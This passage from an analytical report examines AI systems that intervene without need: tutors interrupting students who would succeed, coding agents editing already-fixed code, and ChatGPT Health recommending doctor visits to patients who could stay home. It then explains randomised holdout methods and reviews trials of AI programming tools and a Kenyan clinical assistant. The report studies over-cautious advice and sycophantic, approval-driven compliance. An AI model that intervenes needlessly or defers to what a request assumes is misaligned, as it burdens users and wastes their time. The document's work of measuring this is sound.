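| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 13% | 26% |

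When the teachers knew the outcome, they interrupted on fewer than 3% of such problems. They could evidently leave a successful student alone, but without that knowledge, most interrupted before seeing whether the student would succeed.

The student failed most problems, so a teacher that guessed it needed help would have been right more often than not. But the teachers could have waited for a mistake before intervening. Gemini 3 Flash came close to doing this in mathematics, where it intervened in 37% of episodes. Because it rarely intervened on problems the student would have solved, that figure implies that it intervened on about 94% of those the student would have failed, so it missed few chances to help by holding back.

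GPT-5.2 still intervened in every debugging episode when Teo and colleagues told it to intervene only if truly necessary. The instruction that worked in FixedBench was more specific, describing a check to make and what to do if the bug was gone.

Of the interventions made without knowledge of the outcome, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the remaining 69% did not change whether the answer was right. About three quarters of the interventions were therefore unnecessary for the problem at hand. The teachers' messages also did not reliably help the student with new problems of the same type.

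The share of messages counted as helpful may be too high. The student's answers vary between attempts, so it would have corrected some wrong answers on a second attempt anyway. Teo and colleagues did not compare the helped student with one that resumed at the same point without a message. Chance may also account for some of the harm.

#### Comparison with people

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people online to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them saw the reasoning piece by piece, and the other half read all of it before deciding.

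| On the same brain teasers | People | AI teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened, outcome unknown | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of intervention | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Intervened where the student would have succeeded, outcome unknown | 37% | 72% |
| Intervened where the student would have succeeded, outcome known | 40% | 0% |

People waited much longer than the models and made about half as many false alarms. They also revealed the full solution in 5.4% of their messages, compared with 14.2% for the models. About half of the people had no teaching experience, so the comparison is with ordinary adults rather than skilled teachers.

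People intervened even when they knew the student would succeed. Of their 12 messages in those cases, four praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a faulty step in reasoning that had still led to the right result. These messages would count as unnecessary in a test that scores only right answers, but a real student might learn from the correction or welcome the encouragement.

A simulated student can't lose interest, become frustrated or grow dependent on help, and its response to a message may be a poor predictor of a person's. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared human and simulated users who consulted the same chatbots about medical cases. The simulated users did better on average, and their results only weakly predicted which cases people would get right. INT-BENCH's figures for help and harm are therefore less reliable than its figures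 for how often teachers intervene. In a check with GPT-5.2 on debugging, the teacher intervened every time with each of four student models.

In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students on a university course in 2024 and 2025. Fifty-five percent gave a complete solution, 40% explained an approach, and about 2% offered a hint or prompted the student to try. The chatbot was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and it had no instructions about how to teach. The students had asked for help and nobody measured what they could have done alone, so the study does not show how much of the help was unneeded.

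### Over-cautious health advice

An assistant that sends a healthy person to a doctor gives a more expensive kind of unneeded help. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, varied details such as race and sex to get 16 versions of each, and asked the service to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department. Three physicians decided which level was right.

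For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%). It usually suggested an ordinary appointment and never an emergency department. These responses came from only eight descriptions, so a different set of minor complaints might give a very different rate.

ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for these patients in 95.3% of responses when the description gave only symptoms, and in 34.4% when it also included test results and examination findings. One description was of a 24-year-old man with a sore throat and a slight fever. Given only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often to check for a bacterial infection. When the description also included a negative test for that infection and a normal blood count, ChatGPT Health told him to stay at home every time.

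Advice to see a doctor can be reasonable when nobody has ruled out an infection, even if the visit proves unnecessary. The physicians nevertheless judged from this patient's symptoms alone that he could stay at home. Few people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have test results to give it, so the higher rate is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use.

ChatGPT Health also sometimes recommended too little care. In 33 of 64 responses about emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Most of these errors came from one scenario, a severe asthma attack. In an additional test, it recognized all four textbook emergencies, such as stroke. Its recommendations tended toward the middle of the scale, too urgent for mild complaints and not urgent enough for some dangerous ones. Having to choose a single level of urgency may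 have contributed, since in ordinary use a chatbot could advise staying at home unless the symptoms get worse.

Other tests found less over-caution. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 recommended too much care in 5.3% to 7.3% of responses to questions about breathing problems. These figures are not directly comparable with the 64.8%, which covers only patients who needed no doctor. A third of the breathing cases were high-risk, and few recommendations would be too cautious for those.

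An overall accuracy score can hide over-caution when many of the test cases are emergencies. The six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a system that sent every patient to an emergency department would have scored 50%. The models did well on emergencies but more often confused cases suited to home observation with those suited to a routine appointment.

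A system that intervenes less may also miss more cases that need intervention. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. Both chatbots overstated the urgency of a kidney infection, while the symptom checker classified every non-emergency correctly. But both chatbots sent a patient with acute glaucoma straight to an emergency department, and the checker did not. These results illustrate a possible trade-off but can't measure it, because there was only one error on each side.

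Over-cautious advice can change what people intend to do. In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked 600 adults in Germany how urgent a written medical case was, before and after showing them advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom checker (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025). For cases that people could treat themselves, the share of correct answers fell from 16.3% to 8.1% after ChatGPT's advice, so participants who were already over-cautious became more so. The study used a version of ChatGPT that is now old, and people might decide differently about their own symptoms.

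Unneeded tests can lead to overdiagnosis. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes language models that advised a hospital's cancer specialists and tended to suggest further examinations. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, recommended an advanced scan for several patients and never recommended palliative care. The paper describes this tendency qualitatively and does not establish how many of the examinations were unnecessary.

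### What causes the unneeded interventions?

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the needless edits in FixedBench to the tasks on which developers train coding agents. In a typical task, the program has a real bug and the agent earns a reward if its repair passes a set of tests. Leaving the code alone never earns a reward, so the agent has no chance to learn when that is right. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on different tasks.

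Adding some already-fixed programs to the training tasks might not be enough. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a harmless but needless edit to a fixed program gets the same reward as no edit, and a good repair gets the same reward with or without an unneeded block. The developer would also have to penalise needless changes or reward the agent for reporting that the bug was gone. Goel and colleagues recommend acting at a different stage of training, by removing unneeded blocks from the examples that models learn to imitate. Their results suggest that this is a sensible approach, because agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while constructing the fix and only about 4% while debugging.

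Another possibility is that agents accept whatever the request assumes. A bug report implies that there is a bug, and Gloaguen and colleagues compare the agent's compliance to sycophancy. Their results support this, since GPT-5.4 mini made needless edits in 11.5% to 63.5% of cases depending on a few words in the instructions, although its training was the same throughout. This doesn't explain why the model is so compliant. It could have learned compliance from examples, from tasks that always contained a bug, or from people who preferred answers that did as they asked.

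AI systems gave much of the unneeded tutoring and health advice because they lacked information. The AI teachers almost stopped interrupting successful students once they were given the outcome, and ChatGPT Health sent far fewer healthy people to a doctor when it had their test results. Missing information explains less of the behaviour in FixedBench, where Sonnet sometimes edited the code after stating that the bug was gone.

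Developers of health chatbots may also prefer unnecessary appointments to missed emergencies, which would be defensible because a missed emergency usually does much more harm. But caution doesn't explain why a chatbot told patients with a severe asthma attack to wait a day or two. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest instead that very mild and very serious cases may be too rare in the training data, which would explain both the unnecessary appointments and the missed emergencies.

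Models may also have learned this habit from people. Human developers left unneeded code in their patches too, and the people in INT-BENCH interrupted more than a third of the students who would have succeeded on their own, although neither group was working for thumbs-up ratings.

The differences between tasks make a single cause unlikely. Gemini 3 Flash was the most restrained teacher in INT-BENCH, but three later models from the same series were the only ones that left significantly more unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified. If users' approval had given these models a general tendency to intervene, that tendency should have appeared on both benchmarks. Approval could still encourage unneeded help in one kind of task and restraint in another, as the opposite results at Meta and Cursor suggest.

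None of these studies isolates the effect of approval. They tested finished models, whose developers have mostly not disclosed how they used ratings, and did not compare versions trained with and without ratings. Meta's experiment with heart reactions made that comparison, but it measured hearts, farewells and helpfulness rather than unneeded help. On the present evidence, over-intervention is common in several settings. User approval may be one of the causes, but the results could be explained without it.

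## What can a randomised holdout show that ratings cannot?

A randomised holdout can estimate how users would have fared without help, whereas ratings record how they feel about the help they received. FixedBench and INT-BENCH include test cases known in advance to need no help. A company does not know this about its customers, but it can withhold some of its system's interventions at random and compare the users who received them with those who did not.

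Rating questions usually leave out what would have happened without the help. In a test of *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that offers unrequested help based on sensor data, participants judged whether the help came at a suitable time and whether its content was useful. Someone told that her bus leaves in five minutes could say yes to both, even if she had just read the timetable.

### How the design works

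Suppose an assistant looks for faults in users' programs and offers repairs. A holdout would run as follows:

1. The assistant examines a program and decides whether it would offer a repair. If it would not, the case stays out of the experiment.
2. The software logs the proposed repair before the user sees anything.
3. A random draw decides whether the assistant offers the repair or stays silent.
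4. The developer records the same outcome for both groups, such as whether the program runs without an error for the next week.
5. The developer compares the groups as the draw assigned them, including users who ignored the repair.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including the programmers' skill and the seriousness of the faults. Any difference too large to be due to chance is therefore the effect of offering the repair. Without random assignment, the developer could only compare users who got repairs with users the assistant left alone, who probably had fewer faults to begin with.

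*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to AI agents. In one test, a customer-service agent proposes an action, such as cancelling an order, and the software logs the proposal. A coin flip then decides whether a stronger model reviews the action or the agent carries it out at once. The review is the intervention, and the outcome is whether the agent completes the customer's task. The customers were simulated, so the study demonstrates the method but does not measure what real users need.

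### Ghost ads

Advertisers have long faced a similar problem, because someone who buys shoes after seeing an advertisement for them might have bought them anyway. In *Ghost Ads*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) describe a solution they used on Google's advertising network.

If an advertiser compares everyone eligible to see an ad with everyone in a control group, most people in both groups would never come across the ad, and their purchases add only noise. Johnson and colleagues note that the share who see it can be 3% or less.

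The same dilution would affect an AI assistant. Suppose it would offer repairs to 3% of users, and an offer raises the share of those users who do well from 94% to 96%. If 94% of the other users do well in both groups, the overall share rises only from 94% to 94.06%. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 2.4 million users per group to detect that rise. If the assistant also logs the offers it withholds, 62,000 users per group are enough, because the developer can compare just the 1,860 or so in each group who received an offer or would have received one.

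Advertisers used to identify the control users who would have seen their ad by showing them a charity's ad in its place. This stopped working when platforms began to show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a platform would show an expensive shoe brand's ad to people who visit fashion sites and a sea turtle charity's ad to people who visit nature sites. Shoe sales would then differ between the groups even if the shoe ad had no effect. A developer who gave control users a dummy warning would have the same problem if the system selected who saw it.

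With ghost ads, the platform records when it would have shown the shoe ad to a control user and shows her the next ad in line. Her behaviour then reflects what happens when the shoe company does not advertise, including the chance that a competitor's ad takes the space. Similarly, a user who gets no warning from an AI system may ask a colleague or search the web, and a fair comparison includes whatever she does instead.

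The developer must use the same rule to choose which cases to compare in both groups. On many websites, the publisher can reject an ad after the platform has chosen it, and the platform sees these rejections only for ads it sends. If the platform compared people who saw the ad with control users it expected to see the ad, it might compare 1,000 people with 1,100. Johnson and colleagues therefore predict who would see the ad for everyone, before the platform takes account of the user's group. An assistant that discards some repairs after a final safety check should likewise run the check before random assignment, or the control group will include repairs that no user would have received.

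Later interventions are harder to match. If the first ad leads someone to visit the shop's website, the platform may show her many more ads than it would have shown her counterpart in the control group. It is still fair to compare the groups on the effects of the first ad and everything that follows from it, but not to compare users who saw equal numbers of ads. Similarly, an assistant's first repair changes the program, which changes the faults the assistant will find next.

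Johnson and colleagues used a randomised holdout to test ads aimed at people who had already looked at a shop's products, many of whom might have bought something anyway. The ads raised sales by about 11%. Purchase records from people who saw the ads could not have separated that increase from the sales the shop would have made without the ads.

### A/B tests in which both versions intervene

An A/B test of two models is also a randomised experiment, but it usually has no group without the intervention. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a trial in which people randomly receive one of three reminders to record their meals. Even the control group gets a reminder, with neutral wording. The trial can rank the reminders, but it cannot show whether people would have logged just as many meals without a reminder.

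The same limit applies to comparing two assistants that both rewrite working scripts. If their users do equally well, the developer learns that neither assistant is better, but both could be useless. If one assistant intervenes more often, a test of users' welfare can show whether it serves them better overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, this test would correctly favour Assistant A, with 60 interventions, over Assistant B, with 400, but it would not show whether A's 60 were worth making. Two models also differ in tone, speed and accuracy, so a difference in how well their users do may have nothing to do with how often the models intervene. In a holdout, the developer uses one model and changes only whether its proposal reaches the user.

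### Randomising users, sessions or single decisions

A developer can make the random draw once per user, once per session or at every decision. Health researchers have used all three.

| What the draw assigns | Example | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A user, for the whole study | BariFit, for people who have had weight-loss surgery, sets a step goal every day or allows about one rest day a week | The effect of a lasting policy, including what users learn |
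| A session | A practice tool for psychotherapy students gives AI feedback or none | The effect on work in and soon after that session |
| A single decision | HeartSteps, an exercise app, suggests some activity or sends nothing | The effect over the next half hour, and how it varies with circumstances |

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises the same person repeatedly. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the design with HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of an app that suggests physical activity. Each day had five decision points, set at times when people's activity varies most, and at each one the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 60%. A participant randomised all 210 times would receive about 126 suggestions. The researchers measured the participant's steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point.

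The team set the probability at 60% to send an average of three suggestions a day. It wanted people to see about two, which it considered enough without being a nuisance, and a pilot had shown that they missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or pocket.

The practice tool in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) made a new random draw each time a student chose to start a session. Students who practised more often contributed more data, so the average effect describes frequent users better than occasional ones. The same would be true of a coding assistant that randomised every repair.

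The effect of one intervention can also depend on what the system does afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues separate three questions about reviewing an agent's proposal to cancel an order: what one review achieves if later reviews remain random, what it achieves if none follow, and what would happen if the system reviewed every cancellation. Developers can answer the first directly from the random draws, but the other two require a statistical model because few runs happen to follow any particular pattern of reviews from start to finish.

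They tested that model on nine review policies. They used 2,280 randomised runs to predict how much each policy would improve on never reviewing, then ran each policy 456 times. The result fell within the predicted 95% interval for eight of the nine. This suggests a developer could assess many policies from a single experiment, although the test used a small model and simulated customers.

Randomising each decision can also show where help is worthwhile. In a simulated phone environment, reviews raised the agent's score by 1.8 points across all time and calculation tools, with a 95% interval of −0.2 to 3.8. For the tool that builds a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of actions, so two or three would probably appear to show an effect by chance even if reviews did nothing. They recommend confirming such results in a separate trial.

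A developer can also use more than one unit of randomisation. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a plan to randomise people for four weeks, partly to learn how often occasions for help arise, and then to run a 12-week micro-randomised trial.

### How many grateful users did the intervention help?

Suppose a holdout finds that 96% of users do well with an intervention and 94% do well without it. Of every 1,000 users who receive it, 960 do well, and all 960 might give thanks. Without it, 940 would have done well, so the net gain is 20. The number who owe their good result to the intervention could be anywhere from 20, if it harms no one, to 60, if it harms 40 others.

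| Of 1,000 users, the number who would | If it harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Do well either way | 940 | 900 |
| Do well only with the intervention | 20 | 60 |
| Do well only without it | 0 | 40 |
| Do badly either way | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 960 users do well with the intervention and 940 do well without it. A holdout measures only those two totals, so it cannot distinguish a mild intervention that rescues 20 users and harms none from a drastic one that rescues 60 and harms 40.

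The *probability of necessity* is the share of people who received an intervention and did well who would not have done well without it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive its possible range. If *p*₁ is the share who do well with the intervention and *p*₀ the share who do well without it, then in a randomised experiment the probability of necessity is

at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ and at most (1 − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

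Here the range is from 2.1% (0.02 ÷ 0.96) to 6.25% (0.06 ÷ 0.96). The lower limit is 0 when its formula gives a negative number, and the upper limit cannot exceed 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing the range requires more data or further assumptions.

Without an experiment or such assumptions, a developer who knows only that 96% of users did well after an intervention cannot tell whether 0%, 100% or any share in between of those successful users needed it. This would be true even if every one of them said thanks. With the holdout, the developer can say that at least 900 of the 960 would have done well anyway. Welch and Frankel's estimate for mammography has a similar form to the lower limit, but they had to assume how much screening reduces mortality.

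The lower limit, which many people treat as the exact answer, is exact only if the intervention never turns a good result into a bad one, an assumption that statisticians call *monotonicity*. This assumption is doubtful for AI systems. A repair can break a working program, and in INT-BENCH some students who would have been right gave a wrong answer after a message from an AI teacher. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) offers ways to estimate the exact value, but they require either monotonicity or a different assumption about independence, and according to the paper both may fail in practice.

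A holdout can find no average effect even when some users needed the help. If 95% of users do well in both groups, the help might have changed nothing, or it might have rescued 50 users in every 1,000 and harmed 50 others.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that information about users can narrow the range. Suppose half of the 1,000 users are beginners, who do well 100% of the time with the intervention and 90% without it. The other half are experts, who do well 92% of the time with it and 98% without it. The overall figures are still 96% and 94%. But the intervention must have helped exactly 50 of the 500 beginners and at most 10 experts, so it helped between 50 and 60 users in total. It also harmed at least 30 experts. The developer could keep the intervention for beginners and stop offering it to experts.

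Records of what people choose for themselves can also narrow the range. In an invented case from Tian and Pearl, a randomised trial finds that 1.6% of patients die with a drug and 1.4% die without it. Based on the trial alone, the drug could be responsible for as few as 12.5% of the deaths among those who take it. Of 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 1,000 take the drug and two of them die, while 28 of the 1,000 who refuse it die. At the trial's 1.4% rate, 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took the drug. Those 28 deaths are all among the patients who refused it, so both patients who took it and died would have lived without it. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to give such a clear answer, but a developer could similarly combine a holdout with records of users who switch a feature on or off themselves.

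A holdout cannot show which 20 to 60 people the intervention rescued, because each person is in only one group and nobody observes what would have happened to them in the other. Randomising the same person repeatedly does not solve this, because a warning on Tuesday and no warning on Wednesday concern different situations. A developer can usually tell a grateful user, at most, how likely someone like them was to need the help.

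### How many cases does a holdout need?

The number of cases depends mostly on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% *power*). The number of cases needed in each group is then about

7.85 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

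With success rates of 96% and 94%, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 users per group. Rare harms require far larger samples. If a warning halves the rate of an accident from 2 per 1,000 users to 1 per 1,000, detecting the difference takes about 23,500 users per group. Almost everyone in both groups is unharmed, so nobody could notice the benefit from a few hundred cases.

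Even an experiment of the recommended size, 1,860 cases per group, leaves much uncertainty. If it measures a gain of two percentage points, the 95% interval for the true gain runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The lower limit of 20 users per 1,000 could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 34.

Companies often prefer a small control group because they are reluctant to withhold something they believe in. Johnson and colleagues mention an advertiser that wanted fewer than 2% of users in it. An equal split needs the fewest cases in total, about 3,720 in the 96% and 94% example. If the developer withholds the intervention in only 10% of cases, the total rises to about 11,900, but only 1,190 people, instead of 1,860, go without help that might turn out to be valuable. A service with millions of users can easily supply the extra cases.

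These figures assume that cases are independent. If the developer randomises users and counts 20 repairs for each, each user's outcomes will be correlated, because a careful programmer tends to do well every time. With a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many cases, or about 3,630 per group. Randomising each decision largely avoids this increase, because every user then contributes to both groups.

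*The CAST-framework* (2026), a proposal for studying social media use, lists four things to specify before a micro-randomised trial: the outcome, the smallest effect worth detecting, the expected number of usable decision points per person, and the probability of intervening at each.

### Is it ethical to withhold help?

The most serious objection to a holdout is that someone may be harmed because the system withheld a warning. If the warning in the accident example works, about 47 of the 23,500 people in the control group will have an accident, compared with 23 or 24 of those who receive it. The experiment would allow about two dozen accidents that the company could have prevented. That may be acceptable if an accident wastes an hour of work, but not if it kills someone.

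*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act unprompted, recommends micro-randomised trials only where the benefit is genuinely uncertain and the trial has ethics approval and safeguards. Under those conditions, giving everyone the warning is not obviously kinder. A company that never withholds the warning may never find out whether it frightens people for no reason or sends them for unnecessary tests.

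Researchers can also exclude dangerous situations from the randomisation. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion when its sensors indicated that the participant might be driving. A security assistant could always warn about a known virus and randomise only its warnings about attachments that merely look unusual. As Qian and colleagues point out, the results then apply only to the situations the researchers randomised. Researchers therefore learn little from a holdout about the warnings where a mistake would matter most.

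Refusing a repair that a user asked for is harder to justify than staying silent about a minor flaw, and telling her that the assistant found no bug when it had would be a lie. A developer could instead have the assistant make the requested repair and randomly withhold only the extra edits, such as a duplicate check for an error. This would test the kind of unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found in successful patches.

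### When users learn or affect one another

Users may change their behaviour because the system sometimes stays silent. If a traveller usually gets a warning about dangerous roads, she may take silence to mean a road is safe, in which case the holdout measures the harm of misleading her as well as the benefit of the warning. If suggestions are frequent, people may instead learn to ignore them. HeartSteps might work better when it sends suggestions at 60% of decision points than at 100%, so the measured effect is specific to the rate the researchers chose.

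An experiment can measure this learning. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser whose advice is always correct. One group gets advice every time, and the other gets it on six of the tasks. On the last two tasks, the adviser follows the same rules for both groups, so any difference in how often they accept its advice must come from their earlier experience. If such effects are large, a developer should assign each user to one policy for the whole study.

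Users can also affect each other. A programmer whose assistant withheld a repair may copy the repaired file from a colleague, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the repair's benefit. Sawarni and colleagues assume that one run does not affect another, which is reasonable for separate simulated customers but not for a team that shares its code. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other largely solves the problem, but it requires many teams.

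### Late effects and the choice of outcome

Some consequences appear long after the experiment would normally end. A check for corrupted files may do nothing for a year and then save a company's records. Conversely, a beginner who has every bug fixed for her may finish today's exercise sooner but learn less. A short-term gain can also disappear later. Qian and colleagues give the example of people who walk after a suggestion and then walk less for the rest of the day.

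In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) examined 432 advertising experiments to see whether ads produced lasting gains or only made people act sooner. Similarly, an AI reminder to back up a computer could lead the user to do it only a day earlier than they would have anyway. To tell the difference, a developer has to keep some users in the control group for months. The textbook chapter *A/B Testing* recommends running experiments for more than a month when the developer expects users to tire of a novelty or learn over time.

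The choice of outcome matters as much as random assignment, because a holdout judged by thumbs-up clicks could favour needless repairs, just as an A/B test can. If the developer instead measures whether the program runs, needless repairs will make no difference between the groups. The developer could also record how satisfied users in both groups were with the whole session, to see how far their approval departs from the benefit they received.

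An intervention that improves the outcome may still leave the user worse off. Tang and colleagues define the value of a system as the improvement over silence, or over an existing system, minus the added burden on users, with weights that the developer fixes in advance. Suppose a repair raises the chance of a good result by two percentage points, a good result saves the user 30 minutes, and reading the repair takes her one minute. The repair saves her an average of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes, for a net loss of 0.4 minutes. A good result would have to save her more than 50 minutes for the repair to be worth reading.

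Developers seldom have this information. Tang and colleagues examined 13 benchmarks and studies of systems that offer unprompted help, and none had a design that could establish the long-term benefit of intervening compared with staying silent.

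## What happened when interventions were withheld at random?

In several randomised trials, people thought an intervention helped more than the measurements could confirm. Programmers in early 2025 believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Clinicians in Kenya praised an AI system that reduced their errors but had no detectable effect on their patients' recovery. Other trials found clear benefits.

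### Programmers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the programmers' trial between February and June 2025. The trial is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

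Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Outside forecasters were further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers could tell a long task from a short one. Their time estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But no programmer did the same task both ways, so none could see how much time AI had saved or added.

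The programmers were also free to ignore the AI tools, so anyone who knew exactly when AI would save time could not have lost time by being allowed to use it. Becker and colleagues therefore include over-optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown. The other four are the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unwritten knowledge that the AI could not use, and the tools' unreliability. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and spent about 9% of their time checking and correcting them.

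Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort. That is a good reason to like a slower tool, but it does not explain why they thought the tool was faster.

The participants timed their own work and knew whether they were using AI, so their expectations could have affected the times they reported. But people who believed AI saved time would probably have understated how long their work took with it, which would have hidden part of the slowdown.

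Programmers also wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI. Some of that code may have been unnecessary, like the extra blocks Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches. However, programmers who said AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed down less than the others, so Becker and colleagues do not count this extra work as a likely cause of the slowdown.

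Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. In an earlier controlled trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and by Becker and colleagues' account, GitHub Copilot made them 56% faster. The task was basic and came with tests the programmers could see, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. The experts whom AI slowed in Becker and colleagues' study were maintaining a million lines of their own code.

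### When programmers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Programmers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
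| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest AI saved time, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a trial that would take AI away for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

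Suppose AI cuts the time by 4% on four fifths of a programmer's tasks and by 50% on the rest. If she submits only the first group to the trial, it will show a saving of 4%, but her average saving over all her tasks is about 13% if they are equally long.

Reluctance to work without AI also affected the comparison after tasks were randomly assigned. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is.

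METR names two further problems. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR concludes that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, and that its own estimates are probably too low. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to 2026 tools, but nobody has established how large the current benefit is.

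Refusing to work without a tool is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs-up, but it does not prove that the tool helps. The programmers in the first trial were equally convinced that AI saved them time. The missing tasks bias the estimate downwards only if programmers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. That is plausible, since a person can misjudge the average effect and still know that AI is better at writing routine tests than at redesigning a database.

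Approval can thus make an intervention harder to test, whether or not it works. A company that silently withholds some of its suggestions has less of a problem because users do not choose which tasks enter the experiment, whereas METR has to ask for volunteers. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, tasks set by the researchers, and assigning each programmer to work with or without AI for the whole trial. This last option would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks, but would discourage even more of those who dislike working without AI from taking part.

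### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Its tool AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. A green tick means the tool has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing.

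Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of these clinics between January and April 2025. Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which funded the study. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to have AI Consult. For the rest, the tool ran in "shadow mode": it checked their notes and logged its responses but did not show them to the clinicians.

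As with ghost ads, these logs recorded the interventions that the comparison group would have received. The tool made little difference at first. Clinicians in both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

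A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error per 14 visits. But the panel saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, could reflect better records of the same care. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

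All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult said it improved the care they provided, and 75% of them called the improvement substantial. Another 21 clinicians with access to the tool did not reply. Clinicians also rated about one in eight of the tool's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up.

Penda called patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

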